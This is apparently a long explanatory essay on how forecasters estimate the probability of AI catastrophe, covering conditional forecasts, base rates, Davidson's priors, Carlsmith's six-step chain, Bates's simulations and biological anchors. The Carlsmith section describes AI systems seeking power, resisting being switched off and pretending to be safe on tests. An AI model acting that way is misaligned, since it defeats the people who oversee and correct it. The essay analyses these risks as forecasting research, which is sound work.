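By the same calculation, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade works out at more than 1% a year, over ten times the panel's rate. The difference in events can't explain this gap, because he was estimating the chance that everyone dies, which is a worse outcome than the panel's and should be less likely. Hubinger and the median LEAP expert therefore have a real disagreement about how high the risk is.

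### What a condition changes

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event on the assumption that another occurs. Wave 9 described two versions of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median probabilities of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people were:

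| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

An unconditional forecast is an average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each condition is. For 2050, a 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress would give 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%, which matches the panel's answer. This is only a rough check, since progress could also fall between the two and medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent with each other. Two people who agree about the dangers of AI could therefore state different probabilities because they disagree about the speed of AI research.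 If both accept the 5% and the 1%, someone who is 90% sure of rapid progress should say 4.6%, and someone who thinks it only 10% likely should say 1.4%.

The table doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, uses an election to illustrate the problem. Someone may correctly predict that the economy will be worse if the Democrats win, because a bad economy would help them win in the first place. Similarly, rapid AI progress may be more likely in a future where governments are weak or companies are racing each other, and those conditions could be dangerous in themselves. A government that slowed research without changing anything else might reduce the risk by less than the table suggests. Alexander reports that a forecaster can get closer to cause and effect by adding conditions, for example by comparing slow and rapid progress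 under the same regulations.

### Forecasts that already count on a response

Forecasters also make assumptions about what people will do to prevent a catastrophe. In Wave 9, some expected smaller disasters to make governments impose protective rules before anything could kill 10% of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A forecaster may therefore give a low probability of catastrophe partly because they expect governments to act.

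Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% with strict regulation and 9% without it, and that governments are as likely as not to regulate. Her overall forecast is 5%. A legislator who votes against regulation because he considers 5% tolerable has misread her forecast, which is 9% without regulation. A commenter on Richard Hanania's newsletter similarly argues that some optimistic forecasters probably assume governments will ban or restrict the technology, so their forecasts can't be used as an argument against regulating it.

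This confusion is easy to avoid with asteroids because, as Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an impact involves a purely physical system. Astronomers can calculate how often large asteroids would hit the Earth if nobody did anything, and then estimate separately how much a deflection mission would help. The first number is a baseline that doesn't depend on what governments decide.

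Climate researchers can describe a world that burns fossil fuels without any climate policy, but AI has no such baseline. If nobody did anything, nobody would build AI and it would pose no risk. A forecaster could instead imagine companies building ever more capable systems without any work on safety, but that future is unrealistic because customers want products that do what they are told. Some safety work is therefore part of making AI useful, and it's unclear where ordinary product development ends and protection against catastrophe begins.

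The Delphi study tried to supply a baseline by asking every expert about two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address those risks. The average probability of catastrophe fell from 21.5% in the first scenario to 12% in the second for dangerous capabilities, and from 16.6% to 7% for competition between AI developers or states. For five of the 24 risks, the probability stayed above 10% in the second scenario.

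These figures show that the experts expect precautions to help, but not which ones. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the descriptions short and concede that different experts may have imagined different policies. The meaning of "existing practices" also changes as the industry revises its safety tests, so one expert might treat next year's better test as business as usual and another as a new measure. A forecast would be more useful to a government if it compared futures with and without a particular law.

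### Outcomes that are hard to define

Even when a question has a clear date and condition, the event can be hard to recognise. The exam-based definition of human-level AI that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised is easy to check, but passing an exam is different from doing the work it is meant to prepare people for. LEAP's Wave 8, in spring 2026, asked about work directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

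That definition is more relevant than an exam but much harder to check. The institute therefore asked whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so the forecast is partly about the panel's future opinions. A footnote in the same article gives another definition, which requires AI to outperform the best humans, not just 90% of professionals, on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

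The answer was also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 and, if it did, expected agreement by 2050. An even chance of agreement by 2050 under that condition is only about a 40% chance overall (80% × 50%). The claim that "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century.

Questions about government action raise similar problems. On June 12, 2026, two days after Wave 9 closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count for LEAP's question, though many people would call it a restriction on AI, because the question was about a system's initial release and both models were already out.

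It can be hard to decide whether AI caused a disaster. If a country uses AI to plan a war, a forecaster could attribute the deaths to AI or to the war. When Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chances of several possible precursors of existential risk, one comment was that the categories overlapped and that it was unclear whether wars caused by AI counted. LEAP's experts had the same difficulty. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it was becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others thought the dangers that don't involve AI were also substantial.

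A "permanent loss of humanity's potential" is harder still, since nobody could confirm that it was permanent. Replacing "permanent" with "for a million years" makes the wording precise, but nobody could score the forecast in time to learn from it. A shorter period, such as ten years under the control of AI systems, would make scoring possible if any people were still free to do it, but it would also count losses from which humanity later recovers. People can still hold coherent beliefs about a permanent loss, even though they can't build a track record by forecasting it.

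"What is your p(doom)?" leaves almost all of this open. Someone who wants an answer that others can compare and check should settle five things first:

1. The event: what would an observer see, and how much of it? If both deaths and financial losses matter, ask about them separately.
2. The cause: does AI have to carry out the harm itself, or is it enough that someone used AI to do it?
3. The date: by which day must the event happen?
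4. The conditions: what should the forecaster assume about the speed of AI progress and about new laws? If nothing, the forecaster should state what they expect of both.
5. The judge: who will decide whether the event happened, and from which records?

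## Starting from a reference class or base rate

After choosing an event and a date, a forecaster usually looks for similar past cases. The share of those cases in which the event happened, called the base rate, is the first estimate, which the forecaster then adjusts for anything unusual about the current case. For example, an insurer might start from a 4% crash rate and raise it for a driver whose new job involves a lot of night driving.

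A base rate is harder to estimate when the event has never happened. If none of ten drivers crashed, the observed frequency is zero, but the eleventh driver could still crash. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession, which avoids this problem. He assumed that the event has the same unknown chance on every trial (each driver, day or year), and that every value from 0% to 100% is initially equally plausible. If the event happened in s of n trials, the probability that it happens on the next trial is then (s + 1)/(n + 2). In effect, the forecaster adds two imaginary trials, one with the event and one without. With 40 crashes among 1,000 drivers, this only raises the estimate from 4% to 4.1%. With no crashes among ten drivers, the rule gives 1 in 12, or about 8%.

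If something hasn't happened in n years, the chance of getting through the next year without it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance for the year after that is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Multiplying these together for m years cancels almost everything and leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance that the event does happen within the next m years is therefore:

m / (n + m + 1)

Here is the formula applied twice to human extinction in the next ten years:

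- AI research has gone on for 70 years without causing it: 10/(70 + 10 + 1) = 12%.
- Humans have existed for about 300,000 years without suffering it: 10/(300,000 + 10 + 1) = 0.003%.

Neither number is anyone's estimate. Both use the same formula and period, but the first is about 3,700 times the second, only because the first is based on years of AI research and the second on years of human existence.

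Laplace applied his rule of succession to 5,000 years of recorded sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. He added that anyone who understands what makes it rise should be far more confident. The rule suits a person who knows nothing except the count. In 1956, when AI research had no past years to count, the rule would have given a 50% chance that the field would wipe out humanity in its first year.

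### Davidson's repair of the rule

The most careful attempt to fix this problem is Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Davidson estimated when AGI would arrive, not whether it would cause a catastrophe. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and each year learned only how much time, labour and computing power had gone into AI research, and that AGI had not yet arrived. He then asked what probability this person should give in 2021 to AGI arriving by 2036.

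Laplace's rule gives 16/(64 + 16 + 1), or 20%. Davidson thought this was too high, because the same rule implies a 91% chance that researchers would have succeeded within their first ten years. The 91% also depends on the arbitrary choice of one-year trials. It becomes 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

He replaced the rule with a more general one that has four inputs:

1. The trial: what counts as one attempt, such as a year of research.
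2. The first-trial probability: the chance that the very first attempt succeeds, which Laplace's rule sets at 50%.
3. The start date: when the attempts began.
4. The number of "virtual successes": how firmly a person holds the initial belief. The fewer there are, the faster failures lower the estimate.

Davidson usually sets the last input to one. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success within the next m trials after n failures is m/(N + n + m − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson prefers a first-trial probability of 1/300 when each trial is a year of research. After 64 years of failure, the chance of success within the next 16 years is then 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4.2%. Most of that denominator is the assumed 300 rather than the 64 years of data.

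He based the first-trial probability on four reference classes. The third column below applies the formula to his values.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | At least 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% | Most |
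| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Below 8.9%, or 4.2% | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least |

The class with the best data, mathematical conjectures, is the least relevant, since proving a conjecture is probably not much like building AGI. For the most relevant class, Davidson listed 11 scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. All 11 were successes, so he lowered his conservative estimate to allow for efforts that failed. The third class, transformative technologies, serves as a check on the method. If scientists are pursuing ten such technologies and each gets a high first-trial probability, the method implies implausibly many revolutions per decade.

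Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His reviewers suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. He didn't work out what these classes would imply, but one with so many failures would presumably lower the estimate.

The start date matters less than one might expect. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving it from 1956 to 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable, raises the estimate only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC cuts the estimate to 0.22%, but only if a year of ancient history counts as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the estimate rose to about 3%.

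Changing the definition of a trial has a bigger effect. His central estimate rises from 4% to 8% if every 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers counts as a trial, and to 15% if every 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system counts instead. Both quantities were growing fast, so many more trials would occur before 2036.

Davidson combined these versions, gave a 10% weight to AGI being impossible, and reduced the weight of any version that implied a high probability of AGI before 2020. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%. Choosing low or high values for several inputs at once gave a range of 1% to 18%. For AGI by 2100 he got 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

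The first-trial probability affects the result more than any other input. Decades of failure are weaker evidence than they seem, because 64 years without success lower a yearly chance of 1 in 300 only to 1 in 364. Davidson concludes that past failure alone can't justify a probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. Within his framework, anyone with an estimate that low must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

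A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of the report, rejected the whole approach, arguing that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later trials. Davidson agrees that research isn't a series of identical attempts. He argues that the formula is just a convenient way to assign probabilities to how much effort AGI might take, and that a different formula with similar assumptions would change the answer by less than a factor of two. He tested a version in which researchers have to complete several independent tasks, and it gave similar or slightly higher probabilities for 2036. This answers the objection to the formula, but the first-trial probability still rests on the four weak arguments.

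Updating the simplest version to the end of 2026 gives 70 failed years and ten to go, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or 2.6%, down from 4.2%. Davidson calculated in advance that his overall estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025. The estimate falls because the person in isolation never learns what AI systems can do. People who have watched the systems improve since 2021 have good reason to raise their estimates. The LEAP experts, for instance, give AGI by 2050 a chance of roughly 40%, twice Davidson's central estimate for 2100, though the definitions differ.

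Davidson's central estimate also assumed that spending on computing power for a single AI system would reach $1 billion by 2036, which looks low given how much AI companies now invest. With his central settings, one version based on computing power gives 7% if that spending reaches $100 million and 13% if it reaches $100 billion. He meant his result as a starting point to be revised in light of other evidence, and that evidence should now count for much more than the starting point. He also suggested testing the method by listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most and checking how well it would have predicted them, but he hadn't run this test.

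### Classes proposed for a catastrophe

The arrival of AGI is only one step towards a catastrophe. Forecasters have estimated the probability of extinction from several kinds of past cases, and their estimates differ enormously even for the same ten-year period.

| Reference class | Record | Implied chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Years of AI research | 70 years without extinction | 12% |
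| Vertebrate species since 1900 | 543 lost, out of 29,400 studied | About 0.15% |
| Human survival of natural dangers | At least 200,000 years | Probably below 0.01% |
| Species before modern human influence | 2 in 10,000 lost per century | 0.002% |
| Terrorist attacks, extended to the whole population | More than 13,000 attacks in 50 years | Less than 1 in a billion |

Both extinction rates for other species come from *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*. The recent rate is more than 70 times the older one, mainly because of humans. People who worry about AI may prefer the recent rate, since it includes species that a more capable one drove to extinction. Neither rate accounts for how humans differ from other species. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments and overcome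 our ability to learn and respond to cause human extinction. But that ability also produced nuclear weapons, and humans are the only species to have built something that might wipe them out.

The most rigorous of these estimates concerns natural dangers such as asteroids, volcanoes and unknown hazards. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated how high the yearly risk could be before humanity's 200,000-year survival became implausible. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

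Survivorship bias could make the limits too low, because an extinct species can't study its own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that correcting for this at most roughly doubles the limits in their basic model. If the risk had been very high, the few species that survived to develop science would mostly have done so early and would see a short history behind them, but ours is long. The correction could be much larger if developing science always takes a fixed and very long time, but the researchers consider that implausible.

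Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state that no similar guarantee covers dangers our ancestors didn't face. Their limit of 1 in 87,000 therefore doesn't apply to AI, but it is still useful for comparison. Hubinger's estimate of more than 1% a year is at least 870 times as high. If he is even roughly right, almost all of the danger comes from something new, and humanity's long survival is no reason for comfort.

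Industrial revolutions are a natural comparison for transformative AI because they show how a new technology can change a whole society, but there are very few of them. Davidson assumed two transformative developments in all of history and suggested that the number with an impact comparable to AGI might be zero. If a forecaster treats each of the two as a trial that humanity survived, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 4 chance that the next one will be fatal, but that figure comes almost entirely from the two imaginary trials the rule adds. Steam engines had no goals of their own, so surviving them is little evidence about whether people can keep control of AI.

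There are far more cases of accidents and attacks with many deaths. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the frequency of attacks fell in a regular way as the number of deaths rose. Extending that trend to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of such an attack over 50 years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously. The trend held over a thousandfold range in the number of deaths, and reaching the whole population means extending it by a further factor of about 10 million. No physical theory like the one for asteroids supports that extension.

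The trend's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during those 50 years. Over seven more factors of ten, that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion (10 to the power 1.5 × 7). A similar count for AI would be worse, because there are too few deaths to establish a trend. Those deaths would also come from today's AI, while the warnings concern systems that don't exist yet.

Sceptics may also point out that every past prediction of the end of the world has failed. If there had been 200 of them (an invented figure), Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5%. But this class is mainly about the people who make predictions, and using it means treating a prophet's date and an engineer's argument as the same kind of evidence. It also has severe survivorship bias, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction.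 The list would contain only failures even if some warnings had been well founded.

### The reference class problem

Every event belongs to many classes, and each can have a different base rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem. It affects ordinary forecasts too. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an estimate of someone's risk of a car accident might vary by about 20% depending on the data, so that 4% could become 3.2% or 4.8%. An insurer can work with that much variation, but the highest and lowest figures in the table of catastrophe classes differ by a factor of about 200 million.

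The philosopher Alan Hájek, who also reviewed Davidson's report, argues that every account of probability faces the reference class problem in some form, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency. If beliefs only have to be coherent, a forecaster can assign almost any probability to AI catastrophe and has no guidance in choosing one. If beliefs must also fit the evidence, the forecaster has to decide which past frequencies count, which again means choosing a reference class. Accounts based on logic have the same problem, because the probability depends on which evidence someone includes.

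Hájek proposes treating every probability as relative to a condition. On this view, 12% and 0.003% don't contradict each other, because the first is the chance of extinction given only the record of AI research and the second is the chance given only the record of human existence. This removes the question of which number is true, but a government that has to act on one of them still needs to know which one to use.

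In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) distinguish estimating one individual probability from estimating many at once, and argue that the reference class problem is less severe at scale. This helps insurers more than forecasters of extinction, because an insurer who chooses a bad class for thousands of drivers will see the error in the claims. Extinction is a single case, and its outcome would come too late to correct anyone's choice of class.

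Tetlock defends using reference classes even for events that seemed to come from nowhere, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring. He used several classes to estimate the chance of Greece leaving the euro, so no single one had to be right. If they all give a chance between 5% and 30%, a forecaster has a rough range and can then adjust for what is special about Greece.

The method works well when the classes roughly agree, but for extinction they differ widely. The ordinary average of the first four figures in the catastrophe table is about 3%, nearly all of which comes from the 12% figure. Their geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 0.08%. These two standard averages differ by a factor of almost 40, and including the terrorism figure would widen the gap.

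Narayanan and Kapoor reject every reference class for AI extinction because they think whatever would cause it is too unlike what produced the past cases. They treat this similarity as a matter of degree. It is highest for coin tosses, lower for car accidents, lower still for political crises, and far lower for AI extinction. They accept that earlier breakthroughs and disasters can offer qualitative lessons, but not probabilities of building superintelligent AI or losing control of it.

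Scientific fields have often set out to create an ambitious technology, and how long they took is at least weak evidence about AGI, as Davidson's report shows. Critics therefore go too far when they say there is no reference class for building superintelligent AI. They are right about losing control of it, because nobody has yet built a system that outperforms people at everything and then tried to keep it under control. With no trials to count, Laplace's rule gives 50%, which is only the rule's starting assumption.

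### Adjusting from a base rate

A base rate can correct a bad guess when there is a good reference class. titotal imagines a man named Ed who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. When asked for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years, Ed says 5%, because anything lower would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%, so his guess is about 700 times too high. Some people who give a 5% chance of extinction from AI may be making the same mistake, but there is no record of past cases we could use to show they are wrong, as a geologist could with Ed.

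The starting point also determines how much evidence a forecaster needs. To get from 0.003% to Hubinger's 10%, a forecaster has to multiply the odds by about 3,300. That would take eight independent observations, each three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. A forecaster who starts from the 12% needs no evidence of danger, and would need mildly reassuring evidence to come down to 10%. When forecasters give their starting class as well as their final number, others can see how much of the estimate comes from the class and how much from the evidence.

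Davidson's repair also gives reason to be wary of starting from the 12%. If someone in 1956 had put the chance of AI research causing extinction in its first year at 1 in 1,000, the formula would now give 0.9% for the next ten years. An initial estimate of 1 in 100,000 would give 0.01%. Seventy years without a catastrophe barely change either answer, because such a record is almost equally likely under both. The record is evidence against a high early danger, but few people expected one. Most people who worry about AI expect the danger to begin with systems far more capable than any in that record, so they have to explain how such a system could escape control and estimate how likely each step is.

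## Building a model in place of a theory

A forecaster without a theory can still build a model by writing down what the outcome depends on, giving each factor a number and calculating the result. People have built two kinds for AI risk. A chain model multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. An arrival model extends measurable trends, such as the growth of computing power, to estimate when advanced AI will exist.

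### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain model comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the chance that people will permanently lose control to AI systems by 2070. He argues that money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so a capable system whose goals differ from what people intended could have a reason to acquire these resources and to stop anyone from switching it off.

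Carlsmith limits his argument to systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). The argument has six steps, and the probability he gives each step assumes that all the earlier ones have happened.

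| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
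| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for building such systems was Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. He doesn't argue for it in his report, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He put the probability of strong incentives to build the systems at 80% because planning seems useful for many jobs, though collections of narrow tools might do those jobs just as well.

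He found the 40% estimate for the difficulty of building safe systems much harder to settle. Developers select systems that behave well on tests without directly controlling their goals, so a system might pretend to be safer than it is. But such pretending is a fairly specific behaviour, and developers will be looking for it. Tests should catch many other failures, and companies have reason to fear lawsuits and regulators.

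If dangerous systems look attractive, Carlsmith expects some careless developer to deploy one, unless smaller accidents have frightened people into acting. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina and very far from the defeat of humanity, so he gave only a 40% chance to the step from one to the other. He admits he hardly thought about his final estimate, 95%.

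Small changes to these numbers have a large combined effect. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the result from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten points lowers it to 1.8%. These results differ almost sevenfold, yet few people could say whether their probability for any one step is 40% or 50%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

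In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't publish new probabilities for the steps. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points would explain the increase, and so would raising a single one by much more.

Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers for their probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the danger, gave more than 77%, almost four million times as much. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number much too low. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that 5% implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. That is correct, but much of the confidence comes from the 35% chance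 that nobody can build APS systems by then. If someone can, Carlsmith's numbers imply a risk of about 8%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky argues that this method tends to produce estimates that are too low, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%, and Trump won the nomination. A single result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who survives the early stages has shown strengths that will help in the later ones, so the later probabilities should probably have been well above 50%.

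The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI systems are equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If they are hard to control, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if they are easy, each has a 10% chance. She averages these to get 50% for each step, then multiplies the three steps to get 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, or 36.5%. She forgot that if the first step happens, control is probably hard, which makes the other two likely as well. Carlsmith's probabilities are supposed to take the earlier steps into account, but he accepts that people find this difficult to imagine.

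Using more steps can also lower the final estimate by itself, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who gives 90% to each of ten steps ends up at 35%, even if most of those steps were never seriously in doubt. A catastrophe might also happen without following the chain, for instance if researchers built dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith therefore treats his result as a lower bound on the risk of losing power to AI.

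The forecaster Eli Lifland objected to the direction of the chain. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that people should ask how to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, not just how to avoid a catastrophe. Reaching that state may also take several steps, and multiplying the probabilities of steps makes the final outcome look unlikely, whether it is disaster or safety. If reaching safety takes five steps, each with an 85% chance of success, people succeed only 44% of the time.

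Carlsmith also tried a shorter, three-step version. He gave 65% to APS systems becoming possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the dangerous ones then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't distort his answer, because he says he was already used to the longer version. He also warns that when an event really does depend on many conditions, a short argument can obscure how many things have to go wrong.

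Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about subjective judgment also applies to the chain. If nobody has evidence for a single estimate of the risk, dividing it into six estimates doesn't create any evidence. No trillion-dollar AI disaster has happened, so there is no data on how often people regain control after one, and the 40% for that step is as much a guess as the final 5%. Unlike Yudkowsky's objection, this one gives no reason to think the final estimate is too low rather than too high. Correcting for the multiple-stage fallacy would also require a guess, about how strongly the steps depend on each other.

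The chain does help people see where they disagree. Two reviewers may reach very different estimates only because they disagree about whether people could contain a system that had started to seek power. Comparing each step can also show that reviewers who both reach 5% disagree about all of them.

### "Dissolving" the risk

Carlsmith gave one probability for each step. In the 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates asked what happens if each step has a wide range of plausible probabilities instead. Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk at about 15%.

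Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's steps but assumed that AGI exists, set no deadline and asked separately about people deliberately using AGI to do harm. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe.

Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when they seem likely to be common. Alexander had illustrated their point with a God who flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of none, so an empty sky would not be surprising. For AI, Bates picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers, and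 repeated this 5,000 times.

About half of these simulated forecasts were below 3%, and roughly 5% of them were 50% or higher. Low answers change the product more than high ones do. If a typical answer is 60%, replacing one with 100% raises the product by two thirds, while replacing one with 10% cuts it to a sixth of its value. Bates summarised the simulations as a 1.6% risk by taking the geometric mean of the odds.

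| Calculation | Risk once AGI exists |
|---|---|
| Average of respondents' direct estimates | 23.2% |
| Average answer to each question, multiplied together | 18.7% |
| Ordinary (arithmetic) average of the simulations | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of the simulations | 1.6% |
| Geometric mean without the most extreme answers | About 7% |

The discussion under *Dissolving AI Risk*, the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, showed that the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% came from the choice of average, not from admitting uncertainty. The averages behind the 18.7% were also geometric means of odds. At a commenter's request, Bates multiplied the arithmetic averages of the answers and got 9.74%, almost the same as the 9.65% from the simulations. When the steps are drawn independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, however widely the answers are spread, so the uncertainty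 didn't change the arithmetic average.

Bates and the commenters used the example of a house that may have faulty wiring to discuss which average to use. If an electrician named Smith wired the house, it has a 50% chance of catching fire each year. Otherwise the chance is 1%. Suppose Smith wired 18 out of every 100 houses in the neighbourhood. About nine of Smith's houses and one of the others will catch fire this year, so a buyer who doesn't know who wired the house faces a risk of about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 2.3%, so an insurer who used it to set premiums would charge far too little to cover claims.

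If the simulations represent worlds we might be living in, the arithmetic average is the right one, and Bates's method gives nearly 10%. The arguments for the geometric mean are better when combining the opinions of several equally good forecasters. But each of Bates's simulated forecasters combines answers from different people, and nobody holds the resulting set of opinions. The real respondents' answers were correlated, with some people pessimistic about several steps at once, and multiplying each person's own answers tended to give a higher probability than the simulated combinations did. Bates concedes that the method is very fragile when steps are correlated.

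Bates replied that finding out who did a house's wiring is worth more than knowing any average risk, because the owner of one of Smith's houses should sell it or replace the wiring, while the neighbours need to do very little. That reasoning works for houses, but the AI survey recorded how much people's estimates differ, which isn't the same as how much the danger differs between possible worlds. As one commenter pointed out, a person who expects a fair coin flip to decide humanity's fate would answer 50%, and so would a person who thinks control is equally likely to be very easy or nearly impossible. Bates's method treats their answers identically, although only the second person has any reason to investigate which world we live in.

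Another commenter multiplied six numbers chosen at random between 10% and 90%, which gives 1.6% on average. So a low product may reflect only the number of steps. Bates had tested a four-step version and found that the geometric mean hardly changed, but using a geometric mean had already lowered the estimate.

The survey may be most useful for showing where respondents overall and self-described experts disagreed. Almost all of the difference between the two groups' final estimates came from one question, whether a system with the means to do great damage would go on to disempower humanity. Respondents overall gave this a 57% chance, while the self-described experts gave it 76%.

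### Biological anchors

Arrival models concern the first step in Carlsmith's chain, where there is far more to measure. The most influential early one was the biological anchors report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 review of it, describes the method:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. Cotra used a weighted average of several guesses, one of them based on the computing capacity of the human brain.
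2. Measure how much computation developers use now. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train.
3. Project how fast that amount will grow as companies spend more and chips get cheaper.
4. Add algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same result with less computation.
5. Find the year in which the available computation reaches the required amount.

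Cotra's median estimate was in the 2050s. Alexander now considers that implausibly late, and Cotra had moved it to about 2040 by 2022. He thinks she was right about much else, including that AI would improve mainly through more computation. Her forecast of spending and chip prices was also close.

Cotra's biggest error was assuming that better algorithms would make computation only about 30% more effective each year. A later estimate put the figure near 200%. Over ten years, 30% annual growth makes the same computation 14 times as effective, while 200% makes it 59,000 times as effective. If an AI needs a trillion times as much effective computation as GPT-3 did, and the physical supply of computation grows 3.6-fold a year, the wait is about 18 years at Cotra's rate and under 12 at the higher rate.

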